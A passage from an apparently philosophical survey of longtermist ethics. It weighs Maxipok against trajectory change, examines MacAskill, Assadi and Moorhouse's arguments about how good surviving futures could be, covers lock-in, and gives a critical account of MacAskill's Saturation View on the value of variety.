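The formula gives a catastrophe zero value, so x is worth Px × Kx and the baseline is worth Pb × Kb. The difference between them is the sum of two parts. The "existential impact", (Px − Pb)Kb, is the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The "trajectory impact", Px(Kx − Kb), is the gain from making the surviving futures better.

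These can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that small terrorist groups acquire weapons that could kill everyone, and the chance of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove the risk. But it would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral and cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. If we set the value of the future without this government at 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1, Kb is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The impact of creating the government is

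(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Anyone who follows Maxipok has to support the world government, although it makes the future worse in expectation. If the chance of extinction were 10% instead, the impact would be 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, and the government would be worth having. The example shows that ignoring trajectory impact can lead us to choose the worse option, but it isn't a general argument for accepting danger.

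### Dichotomy

Maxipok would still be good advice if nothing we do could make much difference to the quality of surviving futures. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi's version of this claim, which they call Dichotomy, is that futures cluster around two values, one close to zero and the other very high, and that no action can produce a future outside the two clusters. If differences within each cluster are also small, the only way to do a great deal of good is to make a future in the high cluster more likely.

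Dichotomy looks implausible at first, because an all-powerful dictator could run the world well, badly or anywhere in between. Bostrom answers that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%.

Growing wealth might produce this kind of convergence. Suppose a person's utility is √x + 0.001y, where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. Each extra dollar she spends on herself adds less utility than the one before, and once x reaches $250,000 she gets more from spending on doing good. With $100,000 she keeps everything, but with a trillion dollars she gives away nearly all of it. A rich enough civilisation could therefore devote most of its resources to doing good even if its members are mostly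 selfish.

But the same arithmetic applies to any goal that people never tire of, such as building ever more temples to a favoured god or collecting star systems. A dictator might discover what is morally best and not care, or avoid arguments that could change his mind. Perhaps people would converge after long reflection, but wealth alone gives us little reason to expect it.

Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society they call common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, science continues to advance, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Few of us would trade this society for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If common-sense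 utopia is close to the best possible future, many other surviving futures might be too.

One way to express this is V = W/(W + 1), where W is total wellbeing in some convenient unit and V is the value of the world, which can approach 1 but never reach it. If common-sense utopia has a W of 9, its value is 0.90, while a civilisation with ten times as much wellbeing has a value of only 0.99.

For this to support Dichotomy, the ceiling has to be low enough for most surviving futures to approach it, but high enough that the present world is not already close to it. It also has to apply to our civilisation's future rather than to the whole universe. If it applies to the whole universe, and alien civilisations already contribute a W of one million, then adding the larger civilisation increases V by almost exactly ten times as much as adding common-sense utopia does, just as on the total view. Tarsney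 and Thomas found the same effect for large background populations. If there is no matching limit on how bad things can get, surviving futures could still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

### Whether the best is far better than the rest

Dichotomy might also hold because the best uses of resources are vastly better than ordinary good ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this Extremity of the Best. They define it as true if good uses that fall well short of the best produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as near-best uses. For a hedonist, the best use might be whatever computer hardware generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that used its galaxies for anything else would then have almost no value by comparison, however pleasant it was.

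We have to compare the best uses of resources with the uses that future people are likely to choose. Nearly all possible ways of arranging matter are worthless, but that doesn't tell us how likely people are to choose a valuable one. General Motors makes cars even though nearly all possible arrangements of matter are not cars.

The evidence is mixed even if we assume hedonism. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasure does too. Both findings could be true if pleasure levels off within one kind of experience but varies hugely between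 kinds. For example, having twins might be less than twice as good as having one baby, while either is far better than eating ice cream.

We can also ask which trades seem worthwhile. Would three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years of neutral experience, be better than ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of your life? MacAskill and Assadi think the answer is either no or unclear, which counts against the best possible experience being a thousand times better than the best of your life. But human brains did not evolve for happiness, and other kinds of mind might be capable of much more. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which seems right when the evidence consists mostly of memoirs, surveys and imagined trades.

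They also reply that, even if Extremity of the Best is true, different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If a quarter of the resources go to people who use them in the best way and the rest produce almost nothing of value, the future achieves about 25% of its potential value. Slightly increasing the share held by people with better values makes the future slightly better, and this needn't involve a catastrophe. This seems to be the strongest objection to Dichotomy, although it is weaker if a single group comes to control everything.

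Uncertainty also makes Dichotomy harder to defend. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the future must be worth either 0 or 100, and a 50% chance that every value between them is equally likely. You should then assign a 40% probability to a value between 10 and 90, which is far too high for Dichotomy to hold.

A defender could answer that we should give more weight to theories on which more is at stake. Holding the value of ordinary good things fixed, the best futures are worth far more if Extremity of the Best is true, so it might dominate our calculations even if it is probably false. MacAskill and Assadi respond that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. If we give extra weight to a theory on which the best is a thousand times better than the rest, we should give even more to one on which it is a hundred thousand times better, and more still to one on which it is ten billion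 times better. It is hard to justify lowering our confidence as fast as the stakes rise, so the most extreme theories always dominate and the expected value has no finite limit. That is a good reason to distrust this way of comparing theories.

### How far a good future could fall short

How much we could gain by improving surviving futures depends on how good they would be anyway. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that they would probably fall far short of what is possible. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series that he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, uses a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. It defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future worth more than 0.9 is a "eutopia", and one worth more than 0.5 is "mostly great".

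On this scale, a future worth 0.1 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Giving common-sense utopia such a low score is therefore startling, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious.

They argue from history that a common-sense utopia could contain serious flaws that its inhabitants would not notice. Most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, which often seemed normal at the time. Today we raise tens of billions of farm animals a year in miserable conditions. Such a utopia might treat digital beings as property when they deserve rights, or give them so many votes that it loses something distinctively valuable about human life. Its population might also be far too small, if the total view is right,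 or it might be built around the wrong theory of wellbeing.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as the product of several factors, so that one serious failure removes most of the value. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. They also consider five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected product is (½)⁵, or about 0.03, and only one future in a thousand scores above 0.48.

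This is a toy model, and its results depend heavily on how many factors we include. The expected future achieves 26% of the value of the one-in-a-thousand future with two factors, 7% with five and 2% with ten. The results also depend on the assumption that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital beings properly may be wise about other things too. If all five factors were always equal to one another, the expected product would be 0.17 instead of 0.03.

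### Why most views are demanding

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that most plausible theories of value are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures counts as mostly great. They consider how value grows with resources and whether it has a limit.

| How value grows | What a mostly great future needs |
|---|---|
| Without limit, in proportion to resources | Most of the accessible universe, put to nearly the best use |
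| Up to a limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same, if the universe already contains a lot of value |
| Up to a low limit on humanity's contribution, counting good and bad things separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Up to a low limit on humanity's contribution, after subtracting bad things from good ones | Much less, since it can contain many bad things |

If value has no limit, few possible futures are large enough to come close to the best one. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

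A low limit on humanity's contribution removes this problem but can create another. Suppose one star system of common-sense utopia gets us halfway to the limit for good things, and one star system of misery gets us halfway to an equal limit for bad things. If we count good and bad things separately, a civilisation that fills 10²² star systems with happy people but lets a single one become miserable loses half its value.

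We could subtract the bad things from the good ones before applying the limit. Mostly great futures are then fairly easy to achieve, but the view has strange implications. A future with a million galaxies of misery, and exactly enough happiness elsewhere to cancel it out, would be worth no more than extinction. Yet adding one star system of common-sense utopia would make it mostly great.

Someone with more relaxed standards need not accept any of this. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only theories that can compare every pair of prospects and that obey the axioms of expected utility. Someone who thinks two wonderful futures can be too different to compare may be unable to place either on a scale from 0 to 1. Others will reject the view that value has no limit because of the conclusion about common-sense utopia. On the view they reject, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction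 otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this can seem fanatical.

Moorhouse cautions in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value need not be barren or hollow. Even our own world with all harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

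### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a future in which it survives should be expected to have less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. He calls these quantities Surviving and Flourishing, and multiplies them to get the expected value of the future. His worked examples set Flourishing at 10%, 5% and, at the extreme, 1%.

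If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, the expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, 36 times as large. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

The figure for Flourishing is a judgement based on the arguments that the target is narrow and that future people probably won't all aim at it or reach it through trade. Someone who thinks survival would probably lead to a common-sense utopia, and that such a utopia is worth 0.8, should reject the estimate and worry mainly about catastrophe.

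MacAskill also argues, drawing on the economist Philip Trammell, that preventing a catastrophe is worth less if the worlds most at risk also have worse futures. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a well-run world, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or a badly run one, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. Average Flourishing is 10%. But if we learn that we have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and our estimate of Flourishing should fall to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe was therefore worth about a fifth of what we would have estimated from the average. Risk and Flourishing could instead rise together, for instance if the technologies that make AI more dangerous also make the best futures better.

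### Negative futures and tractability

The model of value as a product of factors between 0 and 1 leaves out futures that are worse than extinction, because such a product can never be negative. Including those futures can change priorities. Suppose 90% of surviving futures are worth 0.2 and the other 10% are worth −1. Raising the value of the terrible futures to 0 would increase the average from 0.08 to 0.18.

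MacAskill replies that his series is not an argument against work on preventing extreme suffering. Flourishing is an average over surviving futures, so it can include futures with negative value even though the toy model does not. He focuses on making good futures better because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than deliberate harms, and because he would give bad things only about four to ten times as much weight as good ones. People who give suffering much more weight than that will want different priorities.

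MacAskill himself thinks the strongest objection is tractability. A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for AI safety research, but rights for digital beings and rules for dividing space would need laws, and often international agreements. Some improvements would also go against the interests of people alive now, who may prefer to own digital workers rather than give them rights.

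He and his co-author estimate that improving Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than improving Surviving, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two differences roughly cancel out. Governments have strong reasons to protect their citizens' lives, but there is no comparable demand for making good use of other galaxies. At the $10 million per life that the US government uses in its calculations, a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills all Americans is worth over a trillion dollars.

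They point out that work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics also seemed intractable a decade ago, until researchers found useful projects and founded organisations to carry them out. This is a fair reason to spend some money finding out what is possible, but a weaker reason to expect success, since we remember the fields that became tractable more easily than those that did not. They estimate that the problem of poor futures is roughly 100 times the scale of the problem of survival, but claim only that the two deserve at least similar priority.

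### Persistence and lock-in

Critics also doubt that anything short of extinction has effects that last, since dictatorships fall and values change.

This objection helps Maxipok less than it seems to. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, we should maximise the probability that *some* civilisation survives, and an AI system that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build one. We would then have no special long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover. Even human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if only humans died out, and gives about even odds that aliens would settle our region if no Earth-originating civilisation did. Preventing human extinction would then mainly affect who lives in our region.

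MacAskill and Assadi also expect some political outcomes to become permanent through what they call lock-in, in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely to leave, or starts on a path towards one. They think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, could make it possible. A world government could train such a system to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and regularly compare the working versions with the original to check that their goals had not changed. The system would then not die, as human rulers do, or be replaced by a successor with different ideas.

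Space settlement could have a similar effect. Attacking across interstellar distances may be so difficult that whoever first settles a star system can hold it indefinitely, in which case the original division of territory might never change. Earlier events could matter too. A dictator who expects to hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and develop AGI before those years run out.

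If this is right, decisions made in the next few decades could affect how good the future is for as long as civilisation lasts. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that important international treaties should expire unless governments renew them, that nobody should be allowed to claim space resources for now, and that no single country or company should dominate the institutions that govern AGI.

These mechanisms make lasting effects plausible, but we also need to know which effects are good. MacAskill argues that people who want to prevent an AI takeover already think they can judge one long-lived civilisation worse than another, so they have no strong reason to refuse similar judgements about human-run futures. This argument works against someone who claims to know nothing about the far future, but a person can be confident that a civilisation run by hostile machines would be bad and still have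 no idea whether American or Chinese dominance would be better in a million years. Expiry dates on treaties are easier to defend because people can support them while disagreeing about what the treaties should say, though those who benefit from the current terms may prefer permanent treaties.

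## The Saturation View, which gives weight to variety

Suppose a civilisation works out which digital mind produces the most wellbeing per unit of energy, then fills every galaxy it can reach with copies of that mind, all living through the same wonderful experience. On the total view, no other use of its resources would be better. In a draft published by Forethought in April 2026, MacAskill, who developed the ideas with Christian Tarsney, argues that this conclusion is a serious fault in the total view and in almost all its rivals, which he calls the monoculture problem. His proposed solution is the Saturation View, an axiology on which near-copies of the same good experience add less and less value.

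### The monoculture problem

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and people differ enormously in their bodies, personalities, interests and accomplishments. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives through the same events. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but Pareto and Anonymity together imply that Homogeneity is better.

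A version with three people shows why. In Variety, a painter has a wellbeing of 98, an explorer 99 and a mathematician 100. Homogeneity contains three copies of the mathematician, each with a wellbeing of 100.

1. Raise the painter and the explorer to 100, and let them go on painting and exploring. Two people are better off and nobody is worse off, so by the Pareto principle this new world is better than Variety.
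2. The new world and Homogeneity both contain three people at 100, so by Anonymity they are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The argument doesn't rely on adding up wellbeing, because Homogeneity also has the higher average and the more equal distribution. Averagists and egalitarians therefore have no reason to object to it. To prefer Variety, we have to give up formal welfarism, the view that how good a world is depends only on the welfare levels in it. MacAskill keeps Pareto and Anonymity only for comparisons between worlds that contain the same types of life or experience.

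One reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that maximising wellbeing would lead to a monoculture. If the mathematician's life includes a friendship with the painter, her copies must be deceived about it, since no painter exists, and deception makes a life worse on desire and objective list theories. If the copies know the truth, they live in a dull world where they never meet anyone different. This is a good objection to copying isolated people, but a civilisation could copy whole communities instead. Some people will find a billion identical Earths much less troubling than a billion identical mathematicians, so they have less reason to want a new axiology.

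### Whether variety matters in itself

MacAskill thinks Homogeneity would be worse than Variety even if variety were neither useful nor a sensible hedge, and he gives four arguments for this. He accepts that it is both, and either could be offered as the whole reason for preferring Variety. Variety is useful because different people discover different things and learn from one another. It is a hedge because, if we don't know which lives are best, a varied future is more likely to include some of them.

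MacAskill first imagines a moment of love or insight so wonderful that you would give up years of ordinary happiness to experience it. It never happens, because the civilisation instead repeats another moment that is very slightly better and uses the same resources. He feels that the world has lost something tremendous.

His second argument is about a single life. He thinks that if we could live for an extraordinarily long time, most of us would choose many different wonderful experiences over endlessly repeating our best one, even if we were guaranteed never to get bored. Some utilitarians judge a world by asking how good it would be to live through every life in it, one after another. On that test, a preference for variety within a life carries over to the world as a whole.

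The third argument is that many things seem to have special value the first time they exist. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than its thousandth replica, and reaching the South Pole was a greater achievement the first time. Experiences might work the same way. The last argument is that valuing variety helps address problems with the Repugnant Conclusion, fanaticism and infinite populations.

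Schwitzgebel's *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what we would hope for on a planet we will never see or affect. He expects us to prefer life to bare rock, a rich variety of species to microbes, and a population with many different values to one in which everybody agrees. He says this is a vivid statement of a judgement he hopes we share, not an argument for it. The thought experiment is also weak evidence about Variety and Homogeneity, because most of the planets he describes differ in total wellbeing as well as in variety.

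A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks we make the same mistake about Homogeneity. We imagine being bored there, although the case stipulates that everyone's wellbeing is at least as high as in Variety. The wellbeing levels already include any harm from monotony, so we count it twice if we then rate the world lower for being monotonous. This double counting may explain much of the intuition. A guarantee of never being bored is hard to take seriously when nobody has experienced anything like it.

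The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from the variety. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's life better. *The Reified Referent*, an online critique of the view, gives the example of two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both have the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good for the people who have them, so even if the first world is better, it is better for neither person, and neither has any reason to care which world is actual.

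MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is good for each person. Strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond what they do for people. He then returns to the example of a single life, where choosing variety over repeating your best moment means giving up some wellbeing at certain times but makes your life as a whole richer. If the boundaries between people are not morally important, he thinks we can say the same of the world.

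The first reply is fair, though it will persuade only people who already accept that something could be better without being better for anyone. The second has a weakness. When I choose a varied life, I get to live it, but nobody lives through the whole of Variety. Anyone who agrees with Rawls that utilitarians ignore the distinction between persons will think MacAskill does too.

### How the view works

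The Saturation View can apply to whole lives or to smaller units such as experiences or satisfied desires. MacAskill prefers experiences. Each experience has a type, which is its qualitative character, including whether it is joy or awe, how complex it is, and what it is about. The level of wellbeing is not part of the type. The types form a landscape in which similar types are close together and every region has a size.

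We calculate a world's value in three steps:

- **Intensity.** A good experience adds positive intensity at its own type, and usually less at nearby types, in proportion to how good it is. Beyond a certain distance it adds nothing. Bad experiences add negative intensity, which we record separately.
- **Illumination.** A saturation function, φ, converts the intensity at each point into illumination between 0 and 1. It is concave, so illumination rises more and more slowly as intensity increases, and approaches 1 without reaching it.
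- **Value.** We add up the positive illumination across the landscape and subtract the negative illumination.

In symbols, the value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

where I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the positive and negative intensity at type s, μ measures the size of regions, and C(s) sets how much a fully illuminated type can contribute. The sum of these limits over the whole landscape is finite. MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each good experience sends current to the lights above its own colour and its neighbours, but a region that is already bright hardly gets any brighter.

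His toy model reduces the landscape to a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is for near-neutral experiences, with wellbeing between −0.01 and 0.01, which affect only that cell. The other eight cells are types of stronger experience. Each stronger experience divides its wellbeing equally between its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally, so a corner type reaches four cells and a type in the middle of a side reaches six. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

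Suppose there are two "red" experiences in one corner, at levels 3 and 5, and a "purple" one at level 6 on the side next to it. Red contributes 8 ÷ 4 = 2 to each of its four cells, and purple contributes 6 ÷ 6 = 1 to each of its six. The four cells they share have an intensity of 3, and purple's other two have an intensity of 1. Positive illumination is therefore 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. Now add a "turquoise" experience at level −4 in another corner. It produces a negative intensity of 1 in each of four cells, so negative illumination is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The world's value is 4 − 2 = 2.

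The value of a monoculture always stays below 6, because one type reaches at most six cells and each cell contributes less than one unit. The value of a varied world can get as close as we like to 9.

| Good experiences in the world | Total wellbeing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One side type | 54 | 5.40 |
| The same side type | 5,400 | 5.99 |
| Two types on opposite sides, in equal amounts | 24 | 6.40 |
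| The same two types, in equal amounts | 5,400 | 8.98 |
| Barely good experiences only | Any amount | Below 1 |

Just 24 units of wellbeing, split between two types, are worth more than any amount of a single type. The grid is misleading in one respect, because two types are enough to reach every cell. In the full theory, MacAskill wants each experience to reach only a tiny part of the landscape. Showing that would take a grid with at least trillions of trillions of cells.

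On the Saturation View, a second copy of a blissful experience is worth nearly as much as the first, and so is a trivially altered copy. Either would add very little if there were already enough similar experiences. MacAskill contrasts this with the idea that two minds with identical experiences are really one mind, so the second adds nothing. On that idea, changing the shade of an object in the background would give the second mind its full value, and the best future could be a vast number of almost identical lives.

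The view can favour an unequal distribution. If a billion people have similar, fairly good lives, it may be better to give all of some spare resources to one person who will live in a completely new way than to share them out. MacAskill accepts this. But making someone richer does not by itself add variety, because her level of wellbeing is not part of what defines her type of life. When two worlds have the same variety, his view never counts inequality as an advantage.

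### Blocking the Repugnant Conclusion

The Mere Addition Paradox reaches the Repugnant Conclusion by adding people with worse lives and then equalising everyone's wellbeing. MacAskill accepts each kind of step only if it doesn't change the type of anyone who already exists. Under that condition, we may make everyone better off while adding more people with good lives, and we may make a fixed population more equal and better off on average.

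He starts with 10⁴⁹ experiences of each of the eight stronger types, all at level 10, which brings the toy world very close to its maximum value of 9. Slightly improving everyone's wellbeing and adding 10¹⁰⁰ experiences at level 0.001 makes the world a little better, as it should. The next step in the paradox would be to move everyone to the same barely positive level. But the stronger types don't exist at that level, so we would have to replace them with experiences from the centre cell. Variety would fall sharply, and the restricted principle would no longer apply. A world with only barely good experiences is always worth less than 1.

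This depends heavily on an assumption MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement, which is that barely good experiences can achieve strictly less than better ones, however many there are and however they are arranged. In his toy model, he guarantees this by confining barely good experiences to one of the nine cells. If every type of experience could exist at a barely positive level and still reach as much of the landscape, a large enough population of barely good experiences could illuminate all of it, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return.

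MacAskill has two defences. First, he argues that some experiences, such as creative insight or a sense of the sublime, can't be barely good, but he sees no reason to expect many types of experience that can only be barely good. Second, he argues that the landscape is a way of organising our moral judgements, so we may shape it to fit them. On his view, we should count only variety worth having, and we can infer from our reaction to the Repugnant Conclusion that a drab world has little of it.

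The second defence makes the solution less impressive, because it shows that valuing variety does not by itself avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill also has to assume that the worst good experiences lack the relevant kind of variety. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum calls this assumption an ad hoc patch and finds it equally plausible that barely good lives could be more diverse than excellent ones. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong points out that the number of distinct experiences may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, leaving plenty of room for 10²⁰ different mediocre lives. It is reasonable to adjust a moral theory until it fits our considered judgements, and people build most theories partly in this way. However, since the result depends on the added assumption, it gives little independent support to MacAskill's claim that variety matters.

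The first defence works better for experiences than for whole lives. A life could contain ecstasy and agony that almost cancel out, leaving it barely worth living but full of variety. MacAskill concedes that, if experiences are the basic units, a large enough population of these "rollercoaster" lives could be better than a smaller population of excellent ones. He doesn't find this repugnant and is commissioning research on whether other people do.

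Using whole lives as the units would have its own drawback, because we would have reason to help people with unusual lives before people with common ones, even if the people with common lives were worse off and we could help them more.

### Ceilings and infinite worlds

Because value has a ceiling, a tiny chance of a vast population can't always outweigh a guaranteed good future. If the guaranteed future has value V and the ceiling is Vmax, a gamble that otherwise yields nothing can be better only if its chance of success is greater than V/Vmax. In the toy model, where the ceiling is 9, a world worth 8 is better than any such gamble with less than an 8/9 chance of success.

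The sequence of ever-riskier bets that leads to fanaticism then stops when extra wellbeing could come only from more of what the world already has in abundance. Suppose each bet offers a 99.9% chance of ten times as much wellbeing and a 0.1% chance of nothing. If every cell has an intensity of 1, the world is worth 4.5. Winning would raise that to about 8.18, so we should accept the bet. If every cell already has an intensity of 1,000, the world is worth about 8.991. The bet has an expected value of about 8.990, so we should refuse it.

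Diminishing returns alone would not prevent fanaticism. Another of Forethought's readers asks why illumination should have a ceiling when it could grow like a logarithm, ever more slowly but without limit. Fanaticism would then return, though the prizes would have to be much larger. MacAskill can answer that some varied worlds seem better than any number of copies of a single life, which suggests a ceiling for each type. But thinking that the millionth copy is worth less than the first gives no reason to accept such a ceiling. MacAskill also has to assume that the whole landscape has finite value.

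The ceiling also gives every infinite world a definite value, even one with infinitely many happy beings and infinitely many miserable ones. Adding a few good lives of very different types improves an infinite monoculture, whereas on the total view it does not.

The Saturation View is much less helpful if every part of the landscape is already full. The infinite universe that Tarsney and Thomas take seriously might contain infinitely many experiences of every type. Each region of the landscape would then be at its maximum, and nothing we do could add any value. MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a world. He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, positive quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number. Each extra good experience then makes the world infinitesimally better, so curing a disease is still an improvement. But if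 the chance that the universe isn't saturated is more than infinitesimal, that possibility will determine almost every choice, because the expected gains if it isn't saturated will outweigh the infinitesimal gains if it is.

### Dependence on other lives

Any view that values variety must violate separability, because whether an experience adds variety depends on what else exists. MacAskill argues that his view's violations are milder than most. If two populations affect completely different regions of the landscape, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. The ancient Egyptians matter to our choices only if we are considering creating people whose experiences closely resemble theirs. By contrast, the variable value theories described in *Population Ethics* approximate the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. On theories like these, almost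 any background population can affect the value of adding people.

MacAskill also wants illumination to grow almost in proportion to intensity until very large numbers of similar experiences exist. He suggests

φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k)

With k = 10, this function differs from a straight line by only about one part in 10,000 halfway to the ceiling, while the function in the toy model has already lost half its value by that point. For ordinary populations, the Saturation View would then give nearly the same answers as the total view. MacAskill compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which works well until conditions become extreme.

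This is reassuring about everyday decisions. But as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum observes, the Repugnant Conclusion also involves enormous populations. The Saturation View implies that an extremely happy life could be worth almost nothing because of similar lives in distant galaxies, and we would probably never find out whether those lives existed. If the Repugnant Conclusion counts against the total view, then this implication counts against the Saturation View.

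According to a newsletter reader, if perfect bliss has saturated its part of the landscape and nobody has ever tasted anything like an M&M, giving one person an M&M could be better than rescuing any number of people from miserable lives and giving them familiar perfect bliss. MacAskill accepts the general point that, near the ceiling, even a very large benefit may add too little value to outweigh a slight loss. He would say that the benefit still outweighs the loss wherever the landscape has enough room left. That reply doesn't help the people who miss out on bliss, who would gain just as much from it whether or not others had already had it.

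### Suffering that saturates

The view is least convincing in worlds where nearly all value is negative, and MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against it. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, then once there is enough suffering of one kind, adding more of it makes the world almost no worse.

Suppose the toy world contains 3,996 units of suffering of a single corner type and nothing good. Each of four cells has a negative intensity of 999, so the world's value is −4 × 0.999 = −3.996. The value can never fall below −4, so adding more suffering of that type can lower it by at most 0.004. A single experience at level 0.005 in the empty centre cell adds about 0.005. Adding that one faint pleasure along with a trillion more units of the suffering would therefore make the world better. MacAskill calls this the cheap suffering problem.

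He could instead let suffering add up without limit, but then fanaticism returns, because a small enough chance of enough suffering would outweigh everything good in the universe. For example, a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could be better than a vastly larger amount of bliss with a minute risk of creating a huge number of lives only just below neutral. A third option is to set the limit on badness much further from zero than the limit on goodness. Additional suffering would then count for little only in more extreme cases, but some amounts of suffering would be too bad for any amount of happiness to outweigh.

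MacAskill replies that anyone who maximises expected value and puts a limit on badness faces a similar problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the universe is otherwise empty and a 50% chance that it already contains immense suffering. An action would create one barely good life in the first case and a trillion terrible lives in the second. If the second universe is close enough to the limit, the added suffering counts for so little that such a person should take the action. This shows that other theories share the problem, but it doesn't make the conclusion any easier to accept. The total view has no such limit, so someone who thinks giving so little weight to added suffering is worse than fanaticism has a reason to stay with the total view.

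It is also unclear whether variety makes suffering worse. MacAskill imagines one hell in which everyone suffers a different torture, and another with the same number of people, all copies of the first hell's worst-off victim. He has a weak intuition that the varied hell is worse, although suffering in it is slightly milder on average. In later replies to critics, he allows that all bad experiences could be treated as a single type, so that their variety makes no difference. Variety would then no longer affect how the two hells compare, but additional suffering would still count for very little as total badness neared its limit, if it has one.

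### Discovering what is worth wanting

The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, objects to the whole approach in *Optimization and its Discontents*. It agrees that a varied future is better than one full of copies, but treats variety as the condition under which people create and discover value. Wilhelm von Humboldt argued that people need a variety of situations to develop their abilities. John Stuart Mill, who used a passage from Humboldt as the epigraph to *On Liberty*, argued that nobody can know in advance which life will suit them. A society that permits different "experiments in living" learns over time which ways of life are worthwhile.

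The Institute thinks much of this knowledge is practical and scattered among families, traders and communities, so no theorist could collect it into a formula. It also cites Karl Popper's argument that we can't know today what we will learn only tomorrow. To use MacAskill's landscape, someone has to decide now how similar two experiences are and how much each could contribute, including experiences that nobody has had. He admits that he chose the structure to produce the axiology he wants. The Institute complains that using the formula means presenting a few people's intuitions as the answer, when they should be one position in a continuing argument.

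This is a strong objection to using the formula as a plan. Nobody could fill in the landscape with any confidence, and a government that tried would probably suppress some of the experiments that might correct it. The objection is weaker against MacAskill's claim about value. The Institute agrees that some futures are much better than others, so it also needs a way to compare them, and writing down the basis for a comparison makes mistakes easier to find.

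The Institute and MacAskill would disagree about a society that had finished experimenting. Suppose everyone had tried thousands of ways of living, argued about them freely, and settled on the same one. The Institute could call this a successful discovery, though it would probably doubt that the search was over. MacAskill would call it a huge loss, because most of the possible kinds of life would be missing. On his view, even a future of joyful and diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were recognisably human.

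He suggests that variety could be what he calls a moral public good. Each group might choose the best life for itself, and together they might produce a monoculture that none wanted. If they all valued variety, they could agree to live in different ways. Someone who cares about variety only as a means of discovery could support the same agreement while there was still something to learn, but would have no reason to enforce it after that.

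## Giving priority to the reduction of suffering

On the Saturation View, adding more suffering of a familiar kind eventually makes the world hardly any worse. Other critics of the total view want to give suffering more weight, because they think the total view lets happiness make up for it too easily. "Suffering-focused ethics" covers views that give special priority to reducing suffering. These views differ sharply on the long-term future.

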